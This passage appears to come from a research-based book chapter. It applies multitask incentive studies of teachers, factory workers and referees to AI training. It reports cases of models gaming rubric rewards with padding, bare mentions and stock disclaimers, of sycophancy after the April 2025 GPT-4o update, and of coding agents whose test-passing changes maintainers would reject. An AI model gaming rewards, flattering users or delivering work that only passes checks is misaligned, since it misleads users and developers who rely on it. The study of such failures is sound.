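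Because chance decided which schools could win, the prizes probably caused these differences. Unannounced visits also showed that the teachers had not shifted effort away from attendance. Headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions, which teachers usually held in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays. The teachers seem to have added hours of narrow work without taking much effort away from anything else, which an agent can do when its total effort is not fixed.

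Factory workers, by contrast, let quality fall when a bonus rewarded only quantity. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, 2015) studied 126 workers in five Chinese firms who packed clocks, assembled alarm parts and did similar jobs. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but checked at most 5 per cent of the products for defects and didn't record who had made them. The researchers offered a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, worth around 40 per cent of base pay on average, and secretly hired inspectors to check everything. Each worker had a period with the bonus and a period with only an encouraging letter, in random order.

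Compared with the letter, the bonus raised output by 16.2 per cent and the defect rate by 72.4 per cent. If defects were rare to begin with, an increase of 72.4 per cent could mean only a small number of extra faults. Both effects depended heavily on how the workers were normally paid. Those on a flat hourly wage produced 29.0 per cent more, and their defect rate rose by 97.0 per cent. Those already on piece rates produced only 3.7 per cent more, with no statistically significant rise in defects. In the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) again find a significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage.

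In Hong and colleagues' model, workers on piece rates have already shifted effort from quality to quantity, so a further bonus has less effort left to shift. This does not mean that piece rates protect quality. The study also compared workers at different factories rather than randomly assigning their base pay. The researchers argue that the two groups were otherwise alike, because each factory chose its pay system to suit its main products and the experiment used only minor supporting jobs.

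The experiment shows that the bonus caused the extra defects. The inspections were secret, so the workers can't have been trying to impress the inspectors. But the experiment can't separate a decision to take less care from the mistakes that anyone makes when working faster, and Hong and colleagues note that their predictions would be the same either way. The remedy depends on the cause. A worker who stopped checking could start checking again at the same speed, but if speed itself causes the faults, as cost-cutting does in the prison model, only slowing down will restore the quality.

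A laboratory experiment can remove most of these ambiguities, but it also leaves out most of what real work involves. In *Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts*, Nuño-Ledesma (2025) had people choose effort levels under contracts of different strength. In the preliminary version, *Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts* (2020), 88 students each chose two numbers per round, one for activity A and one for activity B, and lost more points for higher numbers. A computer played the principal and paid them according to a performance measure, but its own profit depended on quality, and B contributed much more to quality than to the measure. The angle between the two lists of weights was 17 degrees for one group and 71 degrees for the other. By the squared-cosine formula, the best contract can then achieve about 91 per cent of the first-best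 surplus in the first group and 11 per cent in the second.

| Angle | Payment per point of the measure | Effort on A | Effort on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | 1.88 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| 17° | 5.47 (best for this angle) | 17.4 | 20.8 |
| 17° | First best | 9.7 | 27 |
| 71° | 1.88 (best for this angle) | 19.2 | 5.5 |
| 71° | 5.47 | 50.1 | 13.4 |
| 71° | First best | 8 | 58 |

Even under the best contract of this kind, the students at 71 degrees put more than twice the first-best effort into A and less than a tenth of it into B. The measure gave B a small weight, so the stronger payment also raised effort on B, and quality improved. The principal's profit still fell sharply, because getting the extra quality meant also paying a lot for work on A.

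In this experiment the researcher observes effort directly and knows exactly what the first best is, so the wrong mix can only come from the contract or from the students' mistakes. The students' choices were close to the predictions except when the angle was small and the payment weak. They then put about 9 and 10 units into the two activities, although 6 and 8 would have earned them the most. The principal therefore loses less from weak incentives than the theory predicts. But the students had an on-screen calculator and only had to choose two numbers. The experiment shows that people can follow a contract's arithmetic when they have nothing else to consider, but it is weaker evidence of how they behave in a job.

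### When the neglect is small or absent

In most jobs people have more to consider, and several studies that Hong and colleagues review found little or no loss of quality. The most informative may be Chetty, Saez and Sandor's study of academic referees. When an economics journal paid referees to submit their reports before a deadline, they worked faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their reports to the papers' authors, who didn't, became slightly shorter. A norm of careful refereeing should have protected both, so reputation with the editor seems to explain the difference. Norms may still explain why the reports became only slightly shorter.

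An earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same Chinese factories is also consistent with the idea that it matters whether managers can observe quality. Managers there could observe it, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce it. In another case, workers who earned a fixed amount for each car windshield they installed had to replace any faulty one at their own expense, so they had a financial reason to do good work even though the piece rate did not directly reward quality.

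Sometimes paying for quantity even improves quality. Klein (2012), in *A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems*, describes an argument by Al-Ubaydli, Andersen, Gneezy and List that workers assume an employer who pays piece rates is good at monitoring in general, so they take more care over things the employer can't easily measure. That assumption may be wrong, and the effect would presumably fade once workers found out how little the employer checks.

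Complementary tasks may explain a result from India that contrasts with the Kenyan one. Glewwe and colleagues report that when Muralidharan and Sundararaman paid teachers for test scores, pupils also improved in subjects that earned the teachers no bonus and on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding. If better reading helps a pupil in every subject, effort on a rewarded subject improves scores in the others too. But some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple-choice, so better exam technique could have produced part of the gain.

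### What carries over to AI work

A coding agent has much the same freedom as the prison contractor, since it can choose any method that the specification doesn't rule out. Suppose its training penalized every token. Copying a block of code into three places may then take fewer tokens than restructuring the program, but the company has to change all three copies next year. The agent can copy the code without breaking an instruction, just as ESMOR could hire warehouse guards without breaking its contract.

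Training has no equivalent of this bargaining. A contractor who thinks of an improvement can ask for more money and expects to get half of the gain, whereas a model in training gets only what the reward already gives. With the same savings, harm and gains as before, and a reward that counts savings in full and ignores quality, an agent that follows only the reward puts 4 units of effort into cutting costs and none into quality. The whole surplus of 5 disappears, whereas the contractor preserved 3. With a reward reliance of 0.5, the agent gives half weight to both harm and improvement, and puts 2.25 units into cutting costs and 1 into quality. This agent would do better than the contractor, but only because it had absorbed some of the company's aims.

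Reputation also works differently in training. The referees took care over what the editor could see because they would deal with the editor again. A judge that notices poor documentation in training has no effect unless it also marks the work down. In this respect, the student facing a computerized principal is a better comparison than the referee, even though the laboratory was the least realistic of the human settings.

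The Kenyan results may understate how strongly a reward affects an AI model. Some teachers didn't realize until the first prize-giving that absent pupils reduced their chances of winning, and the effect on formula scores was larger in the second year. A model in reinforcement learning makes many more attempts than a teacher has school years, so it has far more opportunity to find the easiest route to a high score. When the prizes stopped, the advantage in formula scores disappeared within a year. A model's trained habits don't fade this way, so a developer who regrets a reward generally has to train the model again.

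The factory results suggest that a comparison of two rewards can miss harm done by earlier training. If a developer strengthens the reward for passing tests in a model that has already had long training on tests, maintainability may change little because most of the loss has already occurred. The developer might then wrongly decide that the reward is harmless, an impression the workers on piece rates would also have given. Finding the loss would require comparing the model with one that never had that training.

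The most uncertain counterpart is the one to professional norms, whatever a language model has absorbed about careful work. Each worker had the factory bonus for about a day, which is hardly long enough to change what someone thinks good work is. But training on a reward changes the model itself, so its reliance on the reward, which the earlier calculations held fixed, could rise as training continues.

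## How to find out what a reward pays for

In the invoice example, the reward weights were given. A real developer has to measure them, because a reward model has no list of weights, and the points assigned to each criterion in a rubric are often a poor guide to what raises the score. Wang and Huang outline a procedure that a developer can follow before anyone uses the model. The developer lists the qualities, estimates the principal's weights, measures the reward's weights, and ranks the qualities by comparing the two. Wang and Huang leave testing the procedure to future work, but several 2026 studies have made some of these measurements for rubrics.

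### Why stated weights are not reward weights

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling a patient to call an ambulance. That advice has a reward weight of 10 only if the judge awards the points when a response includes it and withholds them when it doesn't.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether judges withhold credit when an answer lacks what a criterion requires. They took 1,000 medical answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever one criterion required, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general remarks and kept the required content, the judges gave the credit in 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of cases. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, removing the content behind a 10-point criterion therefore lowered an answer's score by only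 1.8 points on average. Some of the deletions may have been incomplete, which would make the judges look worse than they are. But Fan and Yoon also describe a clear error, in which the judge gave credit for a remark that guidelines vary by region when the rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived.

Even with a perfect judge, a criterion's points would differ from its reward weight because some criteria are harder to meet than others. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, so a criterion's points cancel out if all the answers meet it or none do. If a group has eight answers and each has a 1 per cent chance of meeting a 5-point criterion, that criterion distinguishes between answers in only about 8 per cent of groups. A 1-point criterion that half of all answers meet does so in about 99 per cent of groups.

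Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from educational testing to describe this. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and an answer of quality z meets it with probability

F(a(z − b)),

where F rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when z = b. A high a means that the criterion separates good answers from poor ones sharply. They prove that once two criteria differ in a or b, no fixed set of points makes the best use of the verdicts at every level of quality. As the model improves, the most informative criteria change.

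They replaced the sum of points with an estimate of z, which they updated during training. Averaged over four datasets, a small Qwen model trained on this estimate met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on the sum. The gain is small, and each method had only one training run. The approach also assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality. This may be reasonable for an exam, but it poorly describes a job in which improving test results reduces maintainability.

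A reward can also rise with features that nobody listed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards in four domains, reports that adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised scores by 11 to 23 points out of 100. Longer answers presumably give a judge more text to match to a criterion.

### The procedure and its pitfalls

Wang and Huang suggest estimating the principal's weights by asking experts or studying users. Few people can say what documentation is worth in general, so it probably helps to ask how much worse a particular export would be without it. The answer will depend on the rest of the work. Clear instructions are worth nothing to the company if the export crashes, and a single weight for documentation can't represent that.

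One way to measure the reward's weights is to calculate how the score responds to a small change in the input, which a program can do if the reward comes from a differentiable model. Wang and Huang see this as an advantage over human contracts, where nobody can inspect the appraiser so closely. But the input is text turned into numbers, and no single number stands for a quality such as maintainability. The calculation can show which words affect the score, but someone still has to work out which qualities those words reflect.

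The second method works with any scorer. The developer takes finished answers, edits one quality at a time, and records how the score changes. Suppose that in the invoice job, deleting the explanations of four columns removes what the company counts as 2 units of documentation and lowers the score by 2.4. Documentation then has a reward weight of 2.4 / 2 = 1.2.

An edit usually changes more than one thing. Deleting an explanation, for example, also shortens the answer. A control edit, such as a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, shows how much the score moves when nothing important has changed. The results also apply only to answers similar to the ones the developer edited, and a trained model may produce very different ones. Finally, an edit shows how much a quality affects the score but not how much effort it takes to produce. A model can mention a disease in two words, for example, but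 may need two pages to work out whether the patient has it.

The reward reliance, λ, is harder to measure. Wang and Huang propose comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. In the invoice job, where the amount of a quality is the square root of the effort, the agent produces three times as much of tests passed as of maintainability. In their model this ratio equals

1 + λr / ((1 − λ)w),

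where r and w are the two weights on tests passed. With r = 2 and w = 1, λ must be 0.5. But the scale of the reward is arbitrary. If the developer had recorded the same weight as 4, the same behaviour would imply a λ of one third. The data determine λ only after someone has fixed a common unit for the two sets of weights.

It is also unclear what "without evaluation" means for a trained model. If the developer turns off the tests while the model is working, the model keeps the habits it learned in training, so its behaviour might not change, and the developer would wrongly conclude that λ was close to zero. Comparing the model with its untrained version would show the effect of those habits, but the untrained version is also less skilled, and its behaviour is not necessarily what the principal wants.

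The developer can rank the qualities from the two sets of weights alone, without knowing λ, because the distortion ratio, 1 − λ + λr/w, increases with r/w as long as λ is above zero and the same for every quality. The developer needs λ only to estimate how large the distortion will be and, together with all the weights, to find where in the ranking neglect ends and excess begins.

### An edit test on medical answers

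*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contains the most complete trial of the editing method, because the researchers first measured what raised the reward and then trained models on that reward. The rewards came from rubrics for medical questions, and each rubric typically had 20 to 30 criteria. A judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

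The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them under three versions of the reward. The first added up the criteria in the usual way. The second sorted the same criteria, word for word, into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The third, called ProRubric, also rewrote each group as a short description and added a condition under which the group fails, such as delaying urgent care. The table gives the average change in points out of 100.

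| Edit | Criteria added up | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the ordinary reward, an answer gained more by mentioning an item than it lost by leaving out the answer's most important advice. That loss, 0.9, is about as large as the score change from paraphrasing an answer. With 30 equally weighted criteria, each is worth only 3.3 points, and the judge may not have noticed every deletion.

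Grouping stopped the reward from giving points for names, but it did not increase the points that depended on the key recommendation. Even under ProRubric, deleting that recommendation lowered the score by only 2.2 points. None of the three rewards penalized this deletion much, so any benefit of grouping would have to come mainly from no longer giving points for easy additions.

The incentive changes because a grouped criterion no longer has a fixed price. If an answer's chances of meeting different criteria are independent, the expected gain from meeting criterion i in group k is

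(group k's share of the total weight) × (the probability that the answer meets every other criterion in the group).

When three criteria share 10 of 100 points and are scored separately, each is worth 3.3 points. When they are grouped, an answer earns the 10 points only if it meets all three. Meeting one then adds an average of 8.1 points if the answer has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of the others, but only 0.4 points if those chances are 20 per cent. Grouping therefore gives little reward for meeting one criterion unless the answer is likely to meet the others too.

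### What happened in training

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and measured its coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* was its score on criteria written for each question in HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations. These criteria resemble the ones used in training. *Appropriateness* was its score on general criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

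Training on the sum of the criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have reported an improvement. Answers also became almost four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

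The untrained model gave cautious answers that met few of the question-specific criteria, so a reader who wanted a thorough answer could fairly have complained. But in medicine, AI judges that compared whole answers without seeing any rubric also preferred the untrained model. Among the pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it 66 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94 per cent.

The next table shows how the results changed when the researchers altered one part of the reward or the training. Each result for a trained model is an average of three runs.

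| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Added up, maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Added up, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Added up, one appropriateness criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
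| Same list, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, one appropriateness criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Halving the maximum length made answers 42 per cent shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. This doesn't completely rule out an effect of length, since the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. But the content of the answers seems to have mattered more than their length. The better evidence for this is that the grouped criteria produced answers that were 50 per cent longer than the shortened ones but more appropriate.

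Changing the judge changed the size of the effect but not its direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave the scores in the table, agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1). GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores but ranked eleven models in almost the same order. With a third judge, from the same family as the training judge, the gain in coverage was much larger (17.7 points, compared with 5.5) and the loss of appropriateness was much smaller (8.2, compared with 28.1). A developer who checks a trained model with a judge from the same family as the training judge is therefore likely to get results that make the model look better than it is.

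The training data did not cause the fall in appropriateness either. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate high-scoring answers from a public rubric dataset, appropriateness rose to 66.3. They also tried a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from departing from its untrained behaviour and so works somewhat like a lower λ. A weak penalty removed most of the gain in coverage and left appropriateness near 26. A penalty eight times as strong brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage rose only from 26.6 to 28.4, so the model had learned little.

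In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 after 50 steps but ended at 35.3. ProRubric slows the loss but doesn't prevent it, because it still adds the groups together, so an answer can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

### Where the collapse did not happen

The researchers repeated the comparison in science, general dialogue and writing. They scored appropriateness on four criteria that apply in any domain: answering the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, leaving out padding, and separating established claims from uncertain ones.

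| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested material | Appropriateness after training, criteria added up | Appropriateness after training, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Appropriateness fell most in medicine, where the reward for naming things was largest. In science, typical criteria required an actual derivation, so a name alone earned no reward. Appropriateness still fell there, apparently because extra material of any kind raised the reward.

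An edit test shows what the reward encourages, but not how much the model will improve for other reasons. In writing, the rewards for the two edits were close to those in dialogue, yet appropriateness rose by 16 points, whereas in dialogue it fell by 7. The researchers leave the reason open, but suggest that models trained on writing may work new material into the text rather than append it. The untrained model also had its lowest score in writing, so it may have had the most room to improve there.

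The rubrics also differed between domains. The science rubrics had about 7.5 criteria per question, including some with negative weights, whereas the others had 27 to 32 criteria with positive weights. With only four domains, the study can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric's form.

In science, the two judges that compared whole answers also favoured opposite models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 90 per cent of the pairs where it had a clear preference. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges evidently weighted those qualities differently. Using a language model's overall preferences to estimate the principal's weights will therefore give that model's weights, and another model's may be very different.

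### Separating judging errors from gaps in the rubric

A few months earlier, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues had found a similar reversal and tried to identify its cause (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A reward can mislead because the judge applies the rubric badly or because the rubric leaves something out. To distinguish these causes, they first changed the judge while keeping the rubric fixed, then compared judges that had the rubric with judges that didn't.

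Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then checked the judges' verdicts. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria on which the model had just begun to earn credit and measured the share of that new credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise. These figures probably understate the errors, because credit stood if even one panel member accepted it.

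The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe each of about 53,000 errors. In 36 per cent of them, the judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a compound requirement. In 35 per cent, it treated something implied or missing as if the answer had stated it, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

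They also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the panel's scores rose and stopped narrowing roughly when those scores peaked. The weak judge's scores kept rising until nearly the end of training, so they didn't reveal the problem.

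In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 when given the rubric and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38 when the rubric was withheld. Many criteria state the fact that an answer should contain, so some of the difference comes from copying. The difference still suggests that developers who can put a requirement in the instructions will often gain more from that than from training on it.

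To look for gaps in the rubric, the researchers compared answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those from the untrained model. Panel members who saw the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without the rubric the same members preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

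The prompt for the judges without the rubric still told them to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. The result shows that the rubric and this prompt weight the same qualities differently. The prompt's weighting is plausibly closer to what patients want, but the experiment doesn't test that.

The contents of the rubrics help explain the conflict. Things an answer should contain made up 90.2 per cent of the total weight, and things it should avoid made up 8.6 per cent. During training, satisfaction of the criteria for what to contain rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while satisfaction of the criteria for what to avoid fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Within the second group, answers improved slightly on factual correctness but declined by more on specific prohibitions. Mahmoud and colleagues argue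 that rubric writers can easily list what to include, but not all the ways in which an answer could be misleading or bloated.

Among criteria of the first kind, the model improved most on the easiest ones. It could meet the criteria for safety disclaimers with a stock sentence, and the rate at which it met them rose by 35 percentage points. The rate for criteria that required a specific factual statement rose by 13 points. Disclaimers carried about a sixth as much weight as factual statements but contributed almost half as much to the increase in the total score.

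### Missing criteria or additive scoring?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this and blames the way points are added up, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision with easy points. A developer who accepts the first explanation will write more criteria, while one who accepts the second will keep the same criteria and change how their scores are combined.

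The evidence for missing criteria is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, and comes from a single training run for each setting. They added up the criteria in every run, so their results fit either explanation. They also suggest that the reversal was weaker on HealthBench because its rubrics give more weight (22.5 per cent) to things to avoid. But those rubrics weren't used to train the model or given to the judges that worked without a rubric, so they can't explain why the trained model's answers lost less quality there.

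The evidence about additive scoring is experimental. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, and each of the three grouped runs did better than all three additive runs. Asking the judge for one overall score from the same list worked about as well. That comparison is less well controlled, because the judge may also consider faults that the list doesn't mention, which would amount to adding criteria.

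The same study also contains good evidence for adding the missing quality as a criterion. The researchers added one criterion to the ordinary list, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The scores were still added up, and appropriateness rose to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping. The new criterion was heavily weighted, at between a fifth and a half of the total weight of all the others. It also described nearly what the physicians' criteria measure, so the researchers don't count it as part of their method. A developer who knows what is missing can still add such a criterion.

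Together, these runs let us compare the two explanations directly:

| | No added criterion | Criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The added criterion is worth 8.2 points with ordinary scoring and 6.3 with ProRubric. ProRubric is worth 10.8 points without the criterion and 8.9 with it. Each change therefore helps almost as much when the other is already in place, which is what we would expect if the reward had two separate faults. GPT-5.6-luna's scores show the same pattern with smaller differences. Together the two changes recover 17.1 of the 28.1 points lost in training, which leaves 11 points that neither explanation accounts for. (ProRubric's failure conditions are themselves a kind of added criterion, but removing most of them cost only 2.3 points.)

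In the model of effort, a missing criterion is a reward weight of zero, while additive scoring is a mistake about how the qualities combine, like the one in the sum W for the invoice job. No choice of weights in a sum can fully correct that mistake, which may be why tripling the weight of critical criteria did not improve appropriateness.

### Length and agreement

Length and agreement with the user are two qualities that rewards often overpay, although most readers value neither for its own sake.

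The two rubric studies measured length differently, but both found that answers got longer. Medical answers grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters in one and from 2,086 to 5,778 in the other. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that answers grew less with a stronger judge. With the weak judge, they became 4.1 times as long in medicine and 2.4 times as long in science, compared with 2.8 and 1.6 times with the stronger one. For a given prompt, longer answers met more of the criteria for things to include (a correlation of 0.53), but no more or fewer of the criteria for things to avoid. Answers that met more of the criteria for things to include also contained more false claims, because they made more claims in total and not because a higher proportion were false.

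A simple length penalty may do little to stop answers from getting longer. Every rubric-trained model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lost reward for answers of more than 4,096 tokens. The typical answer could still grow almost fourfold, to 11,700 characters, without being penalized, because that is under 3,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token.

Excessive agreement is harder to detect, because agreeing with a user who is right is correct. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, whether or not it is true. Wang and Huang trace it to human raters who can't reliably tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one. The reward then has a higher ratio of r to w for user satisfaction than for accuracy, so the agent puts too much effort into pleasing people.

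The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI (2025) wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

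On this account, no single reward had to be badly wrong. As an invented example, suppose the main reward gives agreement for its own sake a weight of −0.5 and user ratings give it +1. If ratings make up a fifth of the combined reward, the weight on agreement is −0.2 and the model still learns to avoid flattery. If they make up two-fifths, the weight is +0.1 and the model learns to flatter. A developer who tested each reward separately would miss this change, so the edit test has to use the same combined reward as training.

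OpenAI's checks before release had the same gap as its reward. The standard evaluations gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and released the update. User approval could not be an independent check, because the new reward already favoured responses that users approved of.

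An edit test for agreement can keep the answer fixed and change the view the user states. The developer writes two versions of a question with a known answer, one in which the user states the correct view and one in which the user states a mistaken one, and scores the same correct answer against both. If the score is lower when the answer contradicts the user, the difference measures how much the reward favours agreement. The test needs questions with known answers, so it can't show how much the reward favours flattery about a business plan or a poem.

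## How to check finished work for what its tests leave out

Somebody has to inspect finished work to find out what an agent delivers, because measuring a reward doesn't show this. Software is a convenient case because the same piece of work can go through its tests and then to a human reviewer, and anyone can compare the two results.

Open-source projects have a procedure for such reviews. A contributor submits a *pull request*, which is a proposed change to the code. A *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the project, then either merges it or asks for changes. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has reviewed agents' work this way twice, in its *Research Update* of August 2025 and in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026).

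### How to set up the check

In the invoice job, the developers who will have to maintain the export should review the change. They know things that the change itself doesn't show, such as whether the code base already has a function for writing spreadsheets. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, used a program to search 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for names of existing code outside the proposed change. It found them in 6.5 per cent of the comments, probably an underestimate because the program misses many such references. The study did not establish a robust difference between agents' pull requests and people's.

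Reviewers shouldn't know which changes an agent wrote, because they might hold agents to a different standard. METR didn't tell the maintainers in the March study, but they could still have guessed from the style of the code, or recognised a human change that their project had already merged.

The company should also list the unscored qualities in advance and have reviewers judge every change on each of them. Otherwise a reviewer who finds a bug may stop there and never mention missing documentation. The August study used such a list. The March study recorded only the main reason for each rejection, so its results don't show how many of the faulty programs were also badly written.

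Reviewers are inconsistent, so some human-written changes should be mixed in with the AI's. When METR resubmitted 47 changes that the projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only about 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a raw rate of 34 per cent becomes 50 per cent. This correction assumes that reviewers reject acceptable changes equally often whether a human or an agent wrote them.

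Finally, reviewers should estimate how long each rejected change would take to repair, because a rejection can mean anything from a missing comment to a design that someone has to redo from scratch. Repair time also limits how much a missing quality can matter. If a developer can write the missing documentation in ten minutes, the company loses at most those ten minutes, as long as somebody notices in time.

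### Work that passes the tests but not the review

For the August study, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken a human maintainer between 20 minutes and four hours. The people who made the original changes had written the tests, which the agent could not see. The agent passed the tests in 38 per cent of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

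METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes for five kinds of fault. None was fit to merge as it stood.

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-checker or type errors | 73% | 75% |
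| Other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

The last column covers only four changes, so each accounts for 25 percentage points. But all 15 changes had at least three of the five faults. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The tasks had originally taken 1.3 hours on average. If the estimates are right, a change that nobody would merge could still save most of an hour, not counting review time. METR calls the estimates very rough, and the people who made them had not written the original code.

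The March study was larger and used real maintainers. Four of them, from three projects, reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks were 95 of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. They were much smaller than the August tasks, since the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500.

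The models' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, or 34.9 points below without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions. When METR used a looser standard, counting a change as successful if the maintainer thought it more than 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable, the models still scored about half as well as on the tests.

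METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which were a problem in all four passing changes in August. The gap would probably have been larger if they had applied their project's ordinary rules.

Not all of the gap comes from unscored qualities. The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the issue or because they broke other code, which are failures of correctness that the tests should have caught. The mix of reasons varied between models:

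- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes also turned out not to work.
- With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, so acceptance hardly rose.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker in code quality than the Anthropic models.

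METR counted a change that failed the tests as a test failure, whatever the quality of its code. A model can therefore get more rejections for poor code quality because it fails fewer tests, even if its code is no worse.

METR does not claim that agents cannot pass review. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The agents also had simple set-ups and little prompting about documentation or project conventions, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. The two projects in the August study also have unusually high standards. METR estimates that the gap is widening by 9.6 points a year. It treats this as weak evidence because the estimate falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the sample includes only models that were the best available at release.

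### Why a merge is weak evidence of quality

In everyday use, projects merge agents' pull requests much more often than METR's maintainers did. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made using Claude Code with 567 that the same developers made without it in the same projects. Projects merged 83.8 per cent of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0 per cent of the others. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 71.5 per cent of 33,596 pull requests by five agents.

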